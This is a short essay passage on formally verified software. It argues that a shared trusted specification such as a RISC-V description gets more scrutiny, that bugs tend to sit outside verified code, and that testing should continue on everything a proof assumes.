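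Sharing the trusted text between projects increases the gain. A contract for one user's program may have only one reader, whereas many people have a reason to check the description of RISC-V that the 123-library proofs all depend on. An error in that description could affect all of them. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues also include a description of a processor's instructions, which proofs about other programs could reuse.

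A proof also helps testers decide where to look for bugs. The bugs in lean-zip and in the three distributed systems were all outside the verified code, and MIT's notes mention testing specifications and fuzzing the interfaces to unverified parts. A team that stops testing because its code is verified would lose that benefit.

Moving errors into a short specification is therefore most useful when its readers know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, and when testing continues on everything the proof assumes. Compression and secure messaging come closer to meeting these conditions than most new applications do.
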